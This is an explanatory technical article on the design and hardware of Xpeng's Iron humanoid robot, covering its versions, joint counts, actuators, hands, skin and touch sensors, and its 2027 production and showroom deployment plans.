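# Design and hardware of Xpeng's Iron humanoid robot, November 2026

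## Iron's background and the November 2026 announcement

Iron is a humanoid robot from Xpeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. It is 170 cm tall and weighs 62 kg. Xpeng presented the production version on 25 November 2026 at AI Day, its yearly technology event in Guangzhou, and plans to start mass production in January 2027. Iron will first work as a guide and sales assistant in Xpeng's showrooms, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). Xpeng plans to bring it to homes later.

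Xpeng was founded in 2014 and is based in Guangzhou. It develops cars, driver-assistance software, driverless taxis and small aircraft. At the previous AI Day, in November 2025, its chairman and chief executive, He Xiaopeng, gave the company a new description, "a global embodied intelligence company" (XPENG, 2025). Embodied intelligence means AI that controls a machine in the physical world, such as a car or a robot. He Xiaopeng put Xpeng's 2026 spending on robot research and development at close to 3 billion yuan (about US$450 million) and said that nearly 10,000 people from the car division were supporting the work. The robotics unit, Dogotix, raised about US$900 million in August 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (2026). Part of the motive is defensive, as He Xiaopeng expects carmakers' most dangerous future rivals to be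 companies that have first succeeded with robots.

The 2026 event was Xpeng's eighth and had the theme "Origin", according to 东方财富网's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026), which appeared on a Chinese finance portal and reads like a company release. Much of the programme concerned cars and driverless taxis, which Xpeng linked to Iron through a common design, the Turing embodied intelligence architecture. Monika (2026) reported from the event, in *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots*, that vehicles and robots share computing resources, data infrastructure and control technology under this architecture. Iron walked on stage and gave a speech. Two days later, eight Irons greeted visitors at Xpeng's stand at the Guangzhou Auto Show, showed them around and explained features of the cars, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Plans Global Launch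 in Second Half of Next Year* (2026).

### Basic terms

A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move. A door hinge has one, and a human neck has three because it can nod, turn and tilt. Xpeng counts 76 in Iron, more than half of them in the two hands.

An actuator is the motor, gears and electronics that drive a joint. A robot can have more degrees of freedom than actuators because some joints move passively, like a sprung hinge. EVMagz reported, for example, that He Xiaopeng credited the light stride of the 2025 version of Iron to passive degrees of freedom in its toes.

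By Xpeng's count, Iron has more than 1,500 tactile sensing points, each a place on the robot's surface where a sensor measures contact.

Iron carries three Turing AI chips, processors that Xpeng designed for its cars. Xpeng describes the arrangement as "strong edge, weak cloud", meaning that most of the computing happens on the robot rather than on remote servers. If a walking robot relied on servers, a dropped connection in the middle of a step could end in a fall.

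A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. Xpeng's model, VLA 2.0, does not quite fit the name. The company said in 2025 that it had removed the step that translates the scene into language, so the model converts camera signals directly into action commands. Xpeng uses a separate model, Iron VLM, for understanding and expression, and claims that it can converse in more than a dozen languages.

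An audience often cannot tell whether a robot is running on its own software or being teleoperated, that is, controlled by a person at a distance. Xpeng said that its AI Day demonstrations ran without teleoperation, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026), but outsiders could not check this.

### Versions since 2024

Xpeng had worked on robots for years before it showed the first Iron. In a September 2026 release about its production line, Xpeng described an eight-year development cycle with eight generations of prototypes, including four-legged machines. It first used the name Iron in November 2024.

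| Version | Height and weight | Degrees of freedom, whole body | Degrees of freedom, hand | Turing AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, first Iron | 178 cm, 70 kg | "200" (not comparable) | 22 (unclear whether per hand) | no figure found |
| November 2025, "Next-Gen Iron" | no figure found | 82 | 22 per hand | three |
| 8 September 2026, first unit off the production line | no figure found | 76 | 21 per hand | three |
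| 25 November 2026, production version | 170 cm, 62 kg | 76 | 21 per hand | three |

Xpeng's oldest whole-body figure credited the first Iron with 60 joints and "200 degrees" of freedom, in a release carried by AAP (*XPENG Unveils AI Tech Tree Strategy Upgrade to Reshape Future Mobility*) and other news services. Sixty joints that each moved in three independent ways, like a human shoulder, would give only 180 degrees of freedom. Xpeng probably counted something different later, so the figures of 200 and 82 in the table don't show a fall. On 5 November 2025, the day Xpeng published the figure of 82, Robotics and Automation News (2025) still described Iron as having more than 60 joints and around 200 degrees of freedom.

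The 2025 version changed the robot's appearance the most. Xpeng gave it a humanlike spine, artificial muscles, a soft skin over the whole body and a curved display on the head, and offered to make it in different body shapes. Its walk on stage, which Xpeng compared to a model's on a catwalk, drew wide attention.

By September 2026, Xpeng's count of degrees of freedom for the whole body had fallen by six. One fewer in each hand accounts for two of these, and the other four must have come from the rest of the body, if Xpeng counted the same way both times. Xpeng may have made the change because a robot with fewer moving joints is generally easier to build and has less to break, which would suit one nearing production. XPENG's *IRON, the World's First Advanced General-Purpose Humanoid Robot* (2026) announced the first finished unit. The release is dated 7 September because it went out in the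 evening, American time, when it was already 8 September in Guangzhou.

The production version of Iron is 8 cm shorter and 8 kg lighter than the first version, from 2024. The smaller size alone could explain the weight loss, without lighter materials. Weight grows roughly with the cube of height, so the 2024 robot would weigh about 61 kg if it were shrunk evenly to 170 cm, which is close to the production version's weight.

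### Intended jobs

XPENG (2026) introduced the November version as an "advanced general-purpose humanoid", but plans only a few jobs for it at first. Iron is to start as a shopping guide and tour guide, then move on to training, livestreaming and hosting. He Xiaopeng told the AI Day audience that he wanted Iron to be a "qualified working partner", not "a giant toy" that goes back to the warehouse after the show.

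He Xiaopeng chose to begin in showrooms because the demand is clear and the setting is controlled, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. He also thinks service work makes better economic sense for now. His examples are store guides and museum guides, with industrial work to follow step by step, according to *何小鹏：人形机器人定价将超30万元* (孙, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. About 98% of the robots are to go to outside commercial partners, at a price above 300,000 yuan each.

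The choice also suits what the robot can do now. A showroom guide works indoors on level floors, talks a lot and rarely has to pick anything up. He Xiaopeng acknowledged that Iron's hand abilities are at an early stage, and that the robot withstands splashes but cannot work outdoors in the rain. "It certainly won't be a perfect employee," he said, and he recommended Iron for stable, repetitive tasks.

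Xpeng's earlier plans gave factory work a larger role. *XPeng's AI humanoid robot aiming for mass production in 2026* reports that the first Iron had already entered factory training. In November 2025, Xpeng named the steelmaker Baosteel as a partner that would try the robot in inspection work. Even then, CGTN (2025) reported that the company put guided tours, shopping assistance and directing visitors ahead of any immediate use in factories or households. The order of jobs Xpeng gave in 2026 is therefore at least a year old.

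Xpeng's two most senior executives have given different dates for when the robots will enter homes. He Xiaopeng said at AI Day that broader household adoption could come around 2029 or later, depending on safety and on the robot's ability to do practical tasks. *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Brian Gu, the vice chairman and president, told CNBC that the robots should enter homes and help with chores within one to two years. Both could be right if Gu meant a first few households and He Xiaopeng meant many. But the later date fits better with the plan to send 98% of the robots to businesses, and with the maker's own description of the hands' abilities as early.

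Besides selling the robots, Xpeng plans to charge for software by subscription and for the use of its AI models by the token, the small unit of text or data by which AI companies measure usage. Other companies will be able to develop skills for Iron and sell them through an online store, similar to a phone's app store.

### Production timetable

Mass production of the hardware is to begin in January 2027. In the first quarter Iron will work as a trainee sales assistant in selected Xpeng stores in China, and the official launch will follow in the second quarter. Xpeng plans a global rollout for the second half of the year.

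At the 2025 AI Day, He Xiaopeng set the end of 2026 as the target for starting mass production. That target still stood in October 2026, when TechNode's *XPENG plans humanoid robot deliveries in 2027 and European rollout* (2026) reported first deliveries for the first half of 2027. On 16 November, he told investors on a call that the start had moved to 1 January. The delay is slight, but the change of wording may matter more. In 2025 Xpeng promised "large-scale mass production", whereas the 2026 timetable has "hardware mass production" in January, with new abilities to arrive later as wireless software updates. A robot can thus leave the factory on schedule before it can do much of the work Xpeng intends for it.

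It is less clear when outside customers will be able to buy one. In October, Gu told CNA that Xpeng's own stores would come before external customers (*China's Xpeng targets overseas robotaxi trials next year*, 2026). Kitson gave the second quarter of 2027 for general availability, but Sun Lei reported in National Business Daily that Gu plans to start outside sales in the second half. Xpeng may announce prices and take orders at the second-quarter launch, then make most deliveries later. China's new export controls on legged robots take effect on 29 December 2026, but Xpeng executives don't expect them to affect exports of complete Irons.

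Gu hopes to sell tens of thousands of Irons in 2027. That is ambitious, since He Xiaopeng estimates that the world market for advanced robots may be only tens of thousands of units today, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., which drew on the event coverage. The factory should be able to meet the target if it performs as Xpeng intends. Kitson reported that the line can assemble one robot every 150 seconds, or 192 in an eight-hour shift and about 48,000 over 250 working days. It is less clear whether enough businesses want a robot guide at that price, and the store trials will provide the first evidence.

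### Where the figures come from

Nearly all public information about Iron's construction comes from Xpeng, through its releases of November 2025, September 2026 and November 2026 and its executives' remarks to audiences and reporters. Press reports add quotations and some detail from the stage, but they took their specifications from the company. Several outlets printed the figure of 76 degrees of freedom, but their reports don't independently confirm it.

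Xinhua's *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON takes the stage* (2026) records a live exchange between Iron and He Xiaopeng, and visitors to the auto show saw the robots at close range. These encounters are good evidence that the robots exist, walk and hold a conversation, but observers could not verify the number of joints, battery weight or chip speed by watching. Modern Robotics & A.I., which updated its article on 5 December 2026, had seen no independent testing of Xpeng's figures, and no published test by an outside laboratory or customer has come to light so far.

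## Xpeng's figures for the joints, skeleton and hands

Xpeng has said where 54 of Iron's 76 degrees of freedom are. The fullest breakdown is in *小鹏最新人形机器人来了！今年研发花了30亿，明年1月量产* (2026), an AI Day report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, which lists three for the neck, nine for the waist and hips together, and 21 for each hand. The other 22 are in the rest of the body, chiefly the arms and lower legs. Chinese coverage is more detailed than English coverage, but it gives no figure for the arms or the lower legs.

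At least two human-like layouts can account for the missing 22. The two in the table are inferred from anatomy and Xpeng's remarks about earlier versions.

| Part of the body | Xpeng's figure | Possible layout A | Possible layout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waist and hips | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Hands | 42 (21 each) | 42 | 42 |
| Arms and shoulders | not given | 14 (7 each) | 16 (8 each) |
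| Knees and ankles | not given | 6 (3 per leg) | 6 (3 per leg) |
| Toes | not given | 2 (1 per foot) | 0 |
| Total | 76 | 76 | 76 |

Layout A gives each arm the seven degrees of freedom of a human arm, and each foot a toe joint. Layout B gives each shoulder an extra joint for shrugging and does not count the toes. Layout B has some support from an undated Xpeng page that seems to describe the 2025 version, where the company explains that new degrees of freedom in the shoulders and waist let the robot bend, twist and shrug. The production version may have lost these. Губайловский writes in *Компания XPENG показала серийную версию робота-гуманоида IRON с 1500 датчиками осязания* that Xpeng simplified the design for production, but does not identify the joints the company removed.

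Iron has 76 degrees of freedom, 34 of them outside the hands. Xpeng claims, and 智东西 repeated, that 76 is more than twice the industry average. That comparison means little unless hands are counted the same way in both figures, because a robot with simple grippers could walk and reach as well as Iron with half as many joints.

### What the arm, waist and neck joints do

Placing a hand freely in space takes six degrees of freedom. Three set its position (forward, sideways and up) and three set the direction it points. Each joint adds one adjustable angle, so an arm needs at least six. An arm with five could reach a glass of water but could not always hold it upright. The same rule applies to a foot, and a leg with three degrees of freedom at the hip, one at the knee and two at the ankle has exactly six.

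A seventh joint in the arm lets the elbow move while the hand stays still, as a person's elbow can when their palm is pressed flat on a table. The equation v = J·q̇ relates the joint speeds, q̇, to the six components of the hand's motion, v, where J is a table of numbers that depends on the arm's posture. With seven joints there are six equations and seven unknowns, so at least one nonzero combination of joint speeds always leaves the hand where it is. A robot can use that freedom to keep its elbow away from a shelf or a visitor, or to avoid bending a joint to its limit.

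Waist joints extend the reach of both arms, but Xpeng emphasizes their role in walking more. When a person takes a step, the pelvis turns with the leading leg and lengthens the stride, while the chest and arms turn the other way and cancel much of the twist. A robot without a waist moves its pelvis and chest as one block. According to 快科技's *小鹏IRON人形机器人配备1:1灵巧手* (2026), this is one reason many robots shuffle or take tiny steps. Iron's developers gave He Xiaopeng a rhyme about using the hips and waist, roughly "send the hip forward to step, twist the waist first to turn". According to XPENG's design page, the arms of the earlier version swing partly by their own inertia, which gives the gait more rhythm.

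凤凰网科技's *小鹏IRON无需人工遥控完成随机问答* (2026) reported that the nine waist and hip joints also work together when Iron turns round or sits down. It is hard to tell from watching how much the joints contribute to how Iron moves, because Xpeng also trained the walk on recordings of human movement. A robot with the same waist but poorer software could still shuffle.

The neck's three degrees of freedom let Iron nod and turn its head. A guide needs both movements to face the person speaking, and the same joints can point Iron's head cameras without turning its whole body.

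### Driven, coupled and passive joints

A robot can have driven joints, which have their own motors, passive joints, which have no motor, and coupled joints, which share a motor with another joint. A rod or cable makes one coupled joint follow the other. Human fingers work a little like this, as most people cannot bend the last joint of a finger without bending the middle one too.

Strictly, a coupled joint adds no degree of freedom. If the second joint always turns 0.7 times as far as the first, for example, one number describes the position of both. Some makers count coupled joints anyway, and Xpeng has not said whether it does. 凤凰网科技 described the hand's 21 degrees of freedom as 21 finger joints. If some of those are coupled, the robot can control fewer than 21 movements independently in each hand. The number of motors would show whether this is the case, but Xpeng has not published it.

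The passive toe joint of the 2025 version made its steps smoother, according to Pandaily's *Xpeng Unveils Next-Generation Humanoid Robot “IRON,” Mass Production Planned for 2026* (2025). As the heel lifts, a flexible forefoot stays flat on the floor and the body rolls forward over it. A stiff foot would tip onto its front edge, leaving much less area to balance on. The joint needs no motor, so it adds little weight at the end of the leg, where weight takes the most energy to swing. Xpeng has not confirmed that the production version keeps the joint, or said whether either total, 82 or 76, includes it.

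TechEBlog's *Xpeng IRON Humanoid Robot Reveal* lists 62 "active", or driven, joints for the 2025 version, which would make 20 of its 82 degrees of freedom coupled or passive. That is plausible for a robot with such complicated hands, but TechEBlog gives no source for the number, and it gives the robot the height and weight of the 2024 version. *China's Next Top Robot* (2026), published by the German industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, lists the 2025 version at 173 cm and 65 kg, figures missing from the table of versions above.

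Passive movement in soft parts of the body might explain the old figure of about 200 degrees of freedom, but Xpeng never said how it counted them. The figure of 76 is more believable because Xpeng has at least said which parts of the body most of them are in.

### Skeleton, muscles and skin

Xpeng describes Iron's body in anatomical terms, as bones, muscles and skin. The load-bearing skeleton consists of high-strength steel and a magnesium-aluminium alloy, which 智东西 linked to strength and longer running time. Steel weighs almost three times as much as aluminium for the same volume, and more than four times as much as magnesium. Designers normally use steel for small parts that carry large forces, such as shafts and bearings, and the light alloy for limbs and housings. Xpeng has not disclosed which parts of Iron's skeleton use which material.

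For a given weight, the three metals are about equally stiff when pulled, but a lighter alloy makes a thicker tube, which is much harder to bend. Saving weight in a forearm or shin helps more than in the chest, because the motors have to speed up and slow down the limbs at every movement.

The "muscles" do not appear to move anything, although TechEBlog wrote that they contract and power the joints, and Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* also credited artificial muscles with helping the 2025 version to move. In 智东西's account of the production version, they are closer to padding, a flexible layer beneath the skin that covers the whole body. Their springiness varies to imitate human softness, and the buttocks, for example, need to feel softer than other parts. Actuators produce the movement. Xpeng cut open the leg of the 2025 robot on stage to prove that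 no person was inside, and Jungco (2025), in *XPENG Cuts Open Its Lifelike IRON Robot on Stage*, reported that the cut exposed actuators.

XPENG's *More than $900 million raised* (2026) also uses a more technical name, "fully enclosed and flexible lattice structure", and Lyu (2026), in *XPeng's humanoid robot production line goes live*, uses nearly the same words. The lattice is probably the muscle layer, although Xpeng has not said so outright. A lattice is an open mesh of thin struts. It is mostly air, so it can fill out a thigh or a shoulder without adding much weight, and a manufacturer can make some areas softer than others by changing the thickness or spacing of the struts.

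The outer skin covers the joints. This improves the robot's looks and helps protect people's fingers, which an exposed elbow or knee can trap as it closes. The skin also holds some of the robot's touch sensors.

Because the padding gives the body its outline, Xpeng can build different figures on one skeleton. Hannover Messe described the 2025 version this way, with male and female forms and several body types. Live Science reported that He Xiaopeng expected buyers to choose a robot's sex, hair length and clothing, and compared this to picking the colour and interior of a car. A single skeleton is also cheaper to produce than several, since the costly mechanical parts stay the same.

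A closed covering has drawbacks that Xpeng has said little about. Motors give off heat even when they only hold a limb still, and a layer full of air traps that heat. The skin has to stretch each time a joint bends, which uses some of the motor's torque. Technicians must also get through the covering to reach a faulty joint. Neither the robot's working temperature nor its repair time is public, so it is unclear whether these problems are serious.

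### Actuators and gears

Xpeng designs its own actuators. 智东西 reported that, for the production version, Xpeng developed a single actuator unit for the arm joints that is smaller than a can of cola and detects a torque of less than 0.03 newton-metres. Torque, or turning force, is the force multiplied by its distance from the joint. For a hand 30 cm from the elbow, 0.03 newton-metres corresponds to a push of 0.1 newtons, about the weight of two sheets of office paper. An arm that detects such a light touch could stop soon after brushing against someone, unless friction in the joint hides the signal.

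Sensitivity figures don't show how strong the robot is. Xpeng has not published the torque that Iron's joints can produce, how fast they turn or how much the arms can lift, so a buyer cannot work out whether Iron can carry a box of brochures. Holding a one-kilogram bottle at arm's length, about 60 cm from the shoulder, takes roughly 6 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder for the bottle alone, and more for the weight of the arm.

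Gears largely determine the balance between force and speed. An electric motor turns fast but weakly. A gear with a ratio of 50 to 1 divides the speed by 50 and, after friction, multiplies the torque by nearly 50. It also makes the joint harder to push, because the resistance of the motor's spinning part is multiplied by the square of the ratio, here 2,500. A highly geared arm is therefore strong for its size but gives way less easily when it bumps into someone, unless sensors and software make it yield.

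Xpeng used what it called the industry's smallest harmonic joint in the hand of the 2025 version, according to Parametric Architecture's *XPENG IRON*. A harmonic gear has a thin, flexible toothed cup inside a rigid toothed ring. An oval plug turns inside the cup and presses the cup's teeth against the ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 100 teeth and the ring 102, a full turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, which gives a ratio of 50 to 1 in a single compact stage. Such gears have almost no play, so the software can position a finger precisely. But they are expensive, and the cup flexes with every turn of the plug, so it can wear out or crack under sudden loads. Xpeng has not confirmed whether the 2026 hand uses the same design.

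Xpeng said that key parts such as the legs and hands went through more than ten million tests, according to 凤凰网科技. This is the closest the company comes to giving a figure for wear. Ten million movements of one hand under load would be a good result, since a hand that moved once every ten seconds would take about nine and a half years of eight-hour days to make that many. But the total could also combine many short tests on many parts, and Xpeng did not describe the loads or report the number of failures.

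### The hands

Iron's hands are close in size to an adult man's, 快科技 reported. They also have a human-like number of joints. A common simplified model of the human hand has 21 degrees of freedom, four in each finger and five in the thumb, excluding the wrist. The 21 joints in each of Iron's hands are all described as finger joints, which would fit this layout, but Xpeng has not confirmed that it uses it.

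Fitting strong motors into such a small space is difficult. An electric motor's torque depends roughly on its volume, so a motor half as long and half as wide produces about an eighth as much. A fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle needs 0.8 newton-metres of torque at that knuckle to press with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. A tiny motor that produces 0.01 newton-metres would need a gear ratio of at least 80 to 1. That gearing would make the finger slower and stiffer and put a heavy load on its small gear teeth.

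Some designers avoid this by putting the motors in the forearm and pulling the fingers with cables, or tendons, much as the human hand gets most of its grip from muscles in the forearm. Tendons allow larger motors and slimmer fingers, but they stretch, rub and wear, and they have to pass through a moving wrist. In 2025 Xpeng emphasized a very small harmonic joint, which suggests that it put at least some of the motors in the hand. It has not published where the motors are or how strong the grip is.

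Xpeng claims the hand can perform 33 types of operation. 快科技 listed five groups: grasping, fine assembly, moving an object within the hand, gentle interaction and tool use. 凤凰网科技 named individual movements, such as pinching, twisting, rubbing, pushing, inserting and fastening. Examples include picking up a potato crisp, taking out an egg, turning a Rubik's cube, spinning a pen and writing.

Handling a crisp or an egg requires a light, well-controlled grip but almost no strength. A Rubik's cube is harder because the fingers have to turn one part while holding the rest. None of the examples involves a heavy load. Xpeng did not publish how often each operation succeeds or how long it takes. The number 33 depends on how finely the company divides hand movements. A widely used classification of human grasps happens to have 33 types as well, but it covers only ways of holding an object, whereas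 Xpeng's list also includes assembly and tool use.

Xpeng also heats the hand, keeping the palm between 25 and 40°C. 快科技 described several heat sources, two air ducts and a control system that monitors the surface temperature. He Xiaopeng said most people would not dare put their hand in a robot's, and he wants Iron's to feel neither icy in winter nor hot in summer. The ducts may be just as useful for cooling, since many small motors in a closed hand could make it uncomfortably warm.

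He Xiaopeng argued that Iron needs such a complicated hand mainly to use tools. People design tools for human hands, he said, so a robot's hand must be as nimble as a human one and not merely look like it. He acknowledged that the hands are at an early stage, and Iron cannot yet use very many tools, 智东西 reported. The main benefit Xpeng expects from 42 finger joints is therefore still to come, although the hand may manage a few tools, since tool use is among the 33 operations.

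### The argument over human likeness

He Xiaopeng believes a robot must be highly human-like to enter the workforce. Gasgoo quoted him as wanting a machine with "human form, posture, and behavior" that fits into people's lives and work, though not an exact copy of a human. Doors, stairs, chairs and tools suit the human body, so a robot of the same size and shape can use them without changes to the building. Even a guide has to handle objects, such as the slide clicker, chair, bottle of water and remote control that 快科技 mentioned.

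Xpeng's second reason concerns training. In its August release, the company claimed that a human-like body gives it a natural advantage in using data on everyday human activity. When a robot's limbs have human proportions and bend in the same places, software can copy a recorded movement fairly directly. Otherwise, the software has to convert the movement first, and some postures may have no equivalent.

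He Xiaopeng said in 2025 that the robot's full covering of synthetic skin made it "feel warmer and more intimate", according to Live Science. That may matter more in a showroom than in a warehouse, although a very lifelike machine can unsettle people.

Cost is one of the main objections. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that He Xiaopeng expects profit margins of around 50% on a price above 300,000 yuan. If he means the share of the price left after production costs, a robot sold for 300,000 yuan would cost about 150,000 to build. That leaves roughly 2,000 yuan (about US$300) for each degree of freedom, even if the chips, battery, skeleton and skin cost nothing. Xpeng would need to make precise small actuators very cheaply, with less room for error than on a simpler robot, which is one reason its experience of mass-producing cars matters.

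More joints also mean more parts that can fail. If each joint had a 0.1% chance of a fault in a given month, and faults occurred independently, a robot with 76 joints would have a 7% chance of at least one fault that month, compared with 3% for a robot with 30. The real rates for Iron are unknown. The effect of a fault would also depend on the joint, since a failed knee could make the robot fall, while a robot working as a guide could still talk with a failed finger joint. 创业最前线's *IRON走下产线，小鹏把汽车能力装进另一种智能体* (2026) argued that consistent manufacture may matter more for such a robot than the peak ability of a single unit, and listed fault-free running time and maintenance cost among the open questions.

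Legs are the hardest part of Iron to justify for its first job as a showroom guide. A wheeled base would do almost everything a guide needs on a level showroom floor. It can stand still without using power to balance, and it normally stays upright when switched off. Legs are useful on steps, and Xpeng says that Iron can climb stairs and slopes. They also attract visitors, which has some value to a carmaker that wants people in its stores.

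A robot with human-like arms and hands on a wheeled base could still use most tools and learn from recordings of people's hands, and it would avoid most of the risk of falling. Xpeng's case for the whole human body is therefore weaker than its case for the hands, at least until Iron takes jobs that involve stairs or cramped spaces. The case for the hands also depends on software that can use them.

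## Xpeng's figures for touch and vision

To control Iron's hands well, the software needs measurements of what the fingers touch and how hard they press. Xpeng claims that Iron has more than 1,500 tactile sensing points and that touch sensing covers over 80% of key areas. 智东西 listed the key areas as the hands, arms, buttocks, legs and feet. English reports say "hips" instead of "buttocks".

The 80% applies to those areas, not the whole body. A rule that doctors use for burns counts each arm with its hand as about 9% of a person's skin, each leg with its foot as about 18%, and the buttocks as about 5%, which makes 59% in all. If Iron has human proportions and Xpeng means the entire limbs, 80% of those areas is about 47% of the body. The Chinese wording could also mean only the core parts of each limb, which would make the share smaller. The head, chest, belly and back are not on the list,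 but Iron may have some sensors there too, because Modern Robotics & A.I. introduced the list with "such as".

Xpeng has not explained what it counts as covered. A soft skin spreads pressure sideways, so a sensor can respond to a press a centimetre or two away. A maker could count all the skin within that distance as covered, even if the sensors were far apart.

### How a touch sensor turns pressure into a signal

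Most robot skins use one of three effects: a change in electrical resistance, in capacitance or in a magnetic field.

A resistive sensor has a soft layer filled with conducting particles, often carbon, between two electrodes. Pressing the layer pushes the particles together, which lowers the resistance. A fixed resistor in series converts the change in resistance into a voltage, V = V₀ · R₁ / (R₁ + R₂), where V₀ is the supply voltage, R₁ the fixed resistor and R₂ the sensor. With a 5-volt supply and a fixed resistor of 10 kilohms, a sensor that drops from 90 to 10 kilohms raises the voltage from 0.5 to 2.5 volts. Such sensors are thin and cheap, but their readings lag when the pressure comes off and drift with temperature, which would matter in Iron's palms because Xpeng heats them.

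In a capacitive sensor, two small conducting plates sit on either side of a springy layer. Their capacitance, or ability to store charge, is C = εA/d, where A is the area of each plate, d is the gap between them and ε is a property of the material in the gap. Pressing on the sensor narrows the gap, and narrowing it by 10% raises the capacitance by about 11%. These sensors can detect very light touches, and some also detect a person's hand before contact because the body conducts electricity. Electrical noise from nearby motors can interfere with capacitive sensors.

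A magnetic touch sensor has a small magnet embedded in rubber above a chip that measures magnetic fields. Pressing the rubber moves the magnet closer to the chip, and rubbing it moves the magnet sideways. The chip measures the field in three directions, so software can work out the pressure and the sideways pull. Iron's many motors and steel parts also affect magnetic fields, so such a sensor would need shielding or correction.

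Whatever effect the sensor uses, a converter turns the signal into a number, and software subtracts the reading at rest. A calibration curve, which engineers make by pressing the sensor with known forces, gives the force in newtons. In large skins, the points in each row usually share one wire, as do the points in each column. A grid of 20 rows and 20 columns has 400 points but needs only 40 wires, because the electronics read one point at a time.

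Xpeng has not disclosed which type of touch sensor Iron uses. The only hint is that 智东西 describes the spatial resolution as "one-dimensional/three-dimensional". Makers of touch sensors often call a sensor one-dimensional if it measures only pressure straight into the surface and three-dimensional if it also measures sideways force, so Iron may have some of each. Magnetic sensors are well suited to measuring sideways force, but resistive and capacitive ones can do it too if several sit at different angles under one bump.

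### What the number of points leaves out

The number of sensing points does not indicate the range of force they can measure. Picking up a potato crisp requires a sensor that registers a small fraction of a newton, while contact with people can involve far more force. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for industrial robots that work beside people, allows a sustained squeeze on the hand of up to 140 newtons. A sensor sensitive enough for the crisp may reach its maximum reading well below that force, so one type of sensor is unlikely to suit both the fingertips and the thighs.

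The direction of force matters as much, because objects slip sideways. A half-litre bottle of water weighs about 5 newtons. Two fingers pressing on opposite sides can hold it if 2μN ≥ W, where N is the force from each finger, W is the weight and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and bottle. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with 5 newtons. If condensation halves μ, each needs 10. A sensor that measures only how hard the finger presses gives the same reading on a wet bottle as on a dry one until the bottle moves. A sensor that also measures sideways force can show how close the grip is to slipping.

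The electronics also have to read the skin often enough to catch a slip. The physiologists Roland Johansson and Gunnar Westling found in the 1980s that people tighten their grip roughly 0.07 seconds after an object starts to slip. An object in free fall drops 2.4 cm in that time, and 4.9 cm in a tenth of a second. A robot that read its skin ten times a second would therefore miss many slips, while several hundred readings a second would leave it time to react.

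Xpeng has not published the force range, refresh rate or working life of Iron's touch sensors, or how many of the 1,500 points measure sideways force. Working life may be the hardest of these to get right in a showroom robot, because the skin stretches at every joint and the fingertips rub against everything the robot handles. It is also unclear what happens when a few points fail. Software can often estimate a failed point's reading on the thigh from its neighbours, but a fingertip that stops sensing might spoil the grip.

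### How far apart the points are

The spacing depends on where the points are. If the sensors cover one square metre, somewhat more than half the skin area of a person of Iron's height and weight, then 1,500 evenly spread points would give one for every 6.7 square centimetres, with neighbours about 2.6 cm apart. That is close enough to tell a touch on the forearm from one on the elbow, but a whole fingertip could fit between two points.

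Iron's touch points are unevenly spread. 快科技 reported 375 touch sensors in each hand, or 750 in both. If Xpeng counts each sensor as one point, the hands have about half of Iron's touch points. The table shows the resulting spacing, assuming that the palm side of a hand measures 150 square centimetres and the pad of a fingertip measures 2 square centimetres.

| Assumed arrangement | Area per point | Distance between neighbours |
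|---|---|---|
| 1,500 points evenly over 1 square metre | 6.7 cm² | 2.6 cm |
| 375 points over the palm side of one hand | 0.4 cm² | 6 mm |
| 375 points in the five fingertip pads of one hand | 0.027 cm² | 1.6 mm |
| The other 750 points over the rest of the square metre | 13 cm² | 3.6 cm |

The hands would then have a fairly fine sense of touch and the rest of the body a coarse one. This is sensible, since the robot needs detail where it handles objects, while on a leg it mostly needs to detect contact.

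智东西 also gave a spatial resolution as fine as 1 mm. If the points were 1 mm apart, all 375 would fill less than 4 square centimetres, about two fingertip pads, so they could not cover the hand. Xpeng may have packed points that tightly in a few small patches, or 1 mm may be how precisely the software can locate a touch between points. When a press falls between two points, both respond, and the average of their positions, weighted by force, gives its location. If the points are 6 mm apart and read 3 newtons and 1 newton, the press is about 1.5 mm from the first. This works well for a single contact, but two small contacts between the same points, such as the two prongs of a plug, would look like one.

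Touch sensors are much denser in human skin. In 1979 Johansson and Åke Vallbo recorded signals from single nerve fibres in volunteers' arms and estimated that the palm side of one hand has about 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve units. They estimated a density of about 241 per square centimetre in the fingertip and 58 in the palm. Iron has 375 sensors per hand, or one for every 45 human units. Even if all of them were in the fingertip pads, their density would be 37.5 per square centimetre, less than a sixth of that in a human fingertip.

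That does not make Iron's touch 45 times worse, because the human units come in four types, some of which respond mainly to steady pressure and others to vibration or stretching, and many have overlapping areas. A robot may not need so many to hold a bottle. The comparison shows that "1:1", Xpeng's phrase for its human-like hand, describes the hand's size and perhaps its joints, but not its sense of touch.

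### What touch adds to a grip

He Xiaopeng said at AI Day that many variables in physical contact can't be seen or heard, and he called touch a robot's core sense for understanding the world. Li Yanhui, who runs a company that makes touch sensors for robot hands, made a similar case in 智东西's *能跑马拉松，却拿不稳一瓶水* (2026). Li has a commercial interest in the argument, but the example of a bottle of water with a loose cap is physically sound. Cameras locate the bottle and allow a first guess at the grip force. At contact, the hand has to find the smallest force that holds the bottle steady. Li considers the movement that follows the most important part, because the water shifts, the bottle deforms and the robot must keep adjusting. The robot can crush the bottle by gripping too hard or spill the water by letting go too early.

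Experiments support the general point, though the benefit depends on the task. In *OmniVTLA*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added touch to a vision-language-action model and had robots pick up objects and put them down. With a two-finger gripper, the model succeeded in 96.9% of attempts, against 75% for a comparison model without touch. With a many-fingered hand, it succeeded every time, against 93.8% for the comparison model. The tests were probably small, since the gripper percentages match 31 and 24 successes in 32 attempts, and the 93.8% could be a single failure in 16. The gain with the gripper is large enough to take seriously, but the gain with the many-fingered hand, the type Iron has, could be luck.

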